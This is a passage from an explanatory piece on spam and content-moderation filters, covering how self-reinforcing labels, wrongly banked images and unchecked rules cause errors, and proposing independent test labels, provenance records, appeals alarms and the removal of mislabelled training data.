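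In the 2000s Hotmail polled more than 200,000 volunteers a day, asking each to label a randomly chosen incoming message as good or spam. The sample included messages that the filter had marked for the inbox, the junk folder or deletion. But it left out mail that the service deleted immediately, such as mail from known spammers' addresses, so the poll would not have revealed an address listed by mistake.

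The labels from these reviews should also be used for the test set. With independent labels, the corrected parcel rule scores 100% and the existing one 15.3%, so even a fully automatic test would select the corrected rule. The operator has to keep adding to the test set because sellers and scammers change their wording. Independent test data would not have helped with Discord's bug, which occurred after classification, and would have caught the mistake with the cartoon only if the test happened to include that cartoon.

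Every rule and every training label also needs a record of its origin. A rule's record would include the trigger, the examples, the people who approved it and the version of the software that wrote it. A label's record would show whether it came from the filter's own decision, a blind review or an appeal. Training software could then ignore labels that rest only on the filter's decision. In the parcel example, these make up 10,700 of the day's 10,800 harmful labels, and the other 100 come from appeals that staff wrongly rejected. Records also help operators find related mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly put a cartoon in a bank, the operator can check that reviewer's other entries from the same week. Meta has said that some of its teams were building a tool to determine whether errors in a bank came from technical faults or from people.

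An alarm on successful appeals costs less than any audit. It should track the share of appeals that succeed, which is 50% for the parcel rule, rather than the share of blocks overturned on appeal, which is under 1% and makes the rule look excellent. Suppose that appeals against a sound rule succeed 20% of the time. The first five appeals would then all succeed by chance for only one sound rule in 3,125, so an operator with 10,000 rules could suspend every rule that reached this limit and expect about three false alarms. The cartoon would almost certainly have set off such an alarm within its first few dozen appeals. Meta already had an alarm, but it had no consequence. Meta's circuit breaker adds one by suspending the entry until someone reviews it. An appeals alarm fails where senders never learn that the filter has blocked them.

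When an operator withdraws a rule, it must also remove the training examples that the rule produced. After 30 days the parcel rule would have left 324,000 messages labelled harmful, including 27,000 real scams. Deleting all of them loses the real scams, but staff can label a sample and restore the scams they find. If a language model has written imitations of the mislabelled messages, as in the experiments of Peng and colleagues, the operator must delete those too, and can find them only if it recorded where they came from. It must then retrain the filter, because deleting an example doesn't change weights already trained on it.

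Penalties that result from a wrong rule need to be reversed too. After the Oversight Board chose the cartoon case, Meta reversed the remaining removals, along with any strikes and restrictions on users' accounts. It also moves some wrongly banked images to "ignore" banks, which tell the software to leave copies alone, so the same mistake is less likely to recur. But if a reviewer puts a harmful image in an "ignore" bank by mistake, it could pass every time, and its victims would have to get Meta's attention before anyone looked at the entry again.
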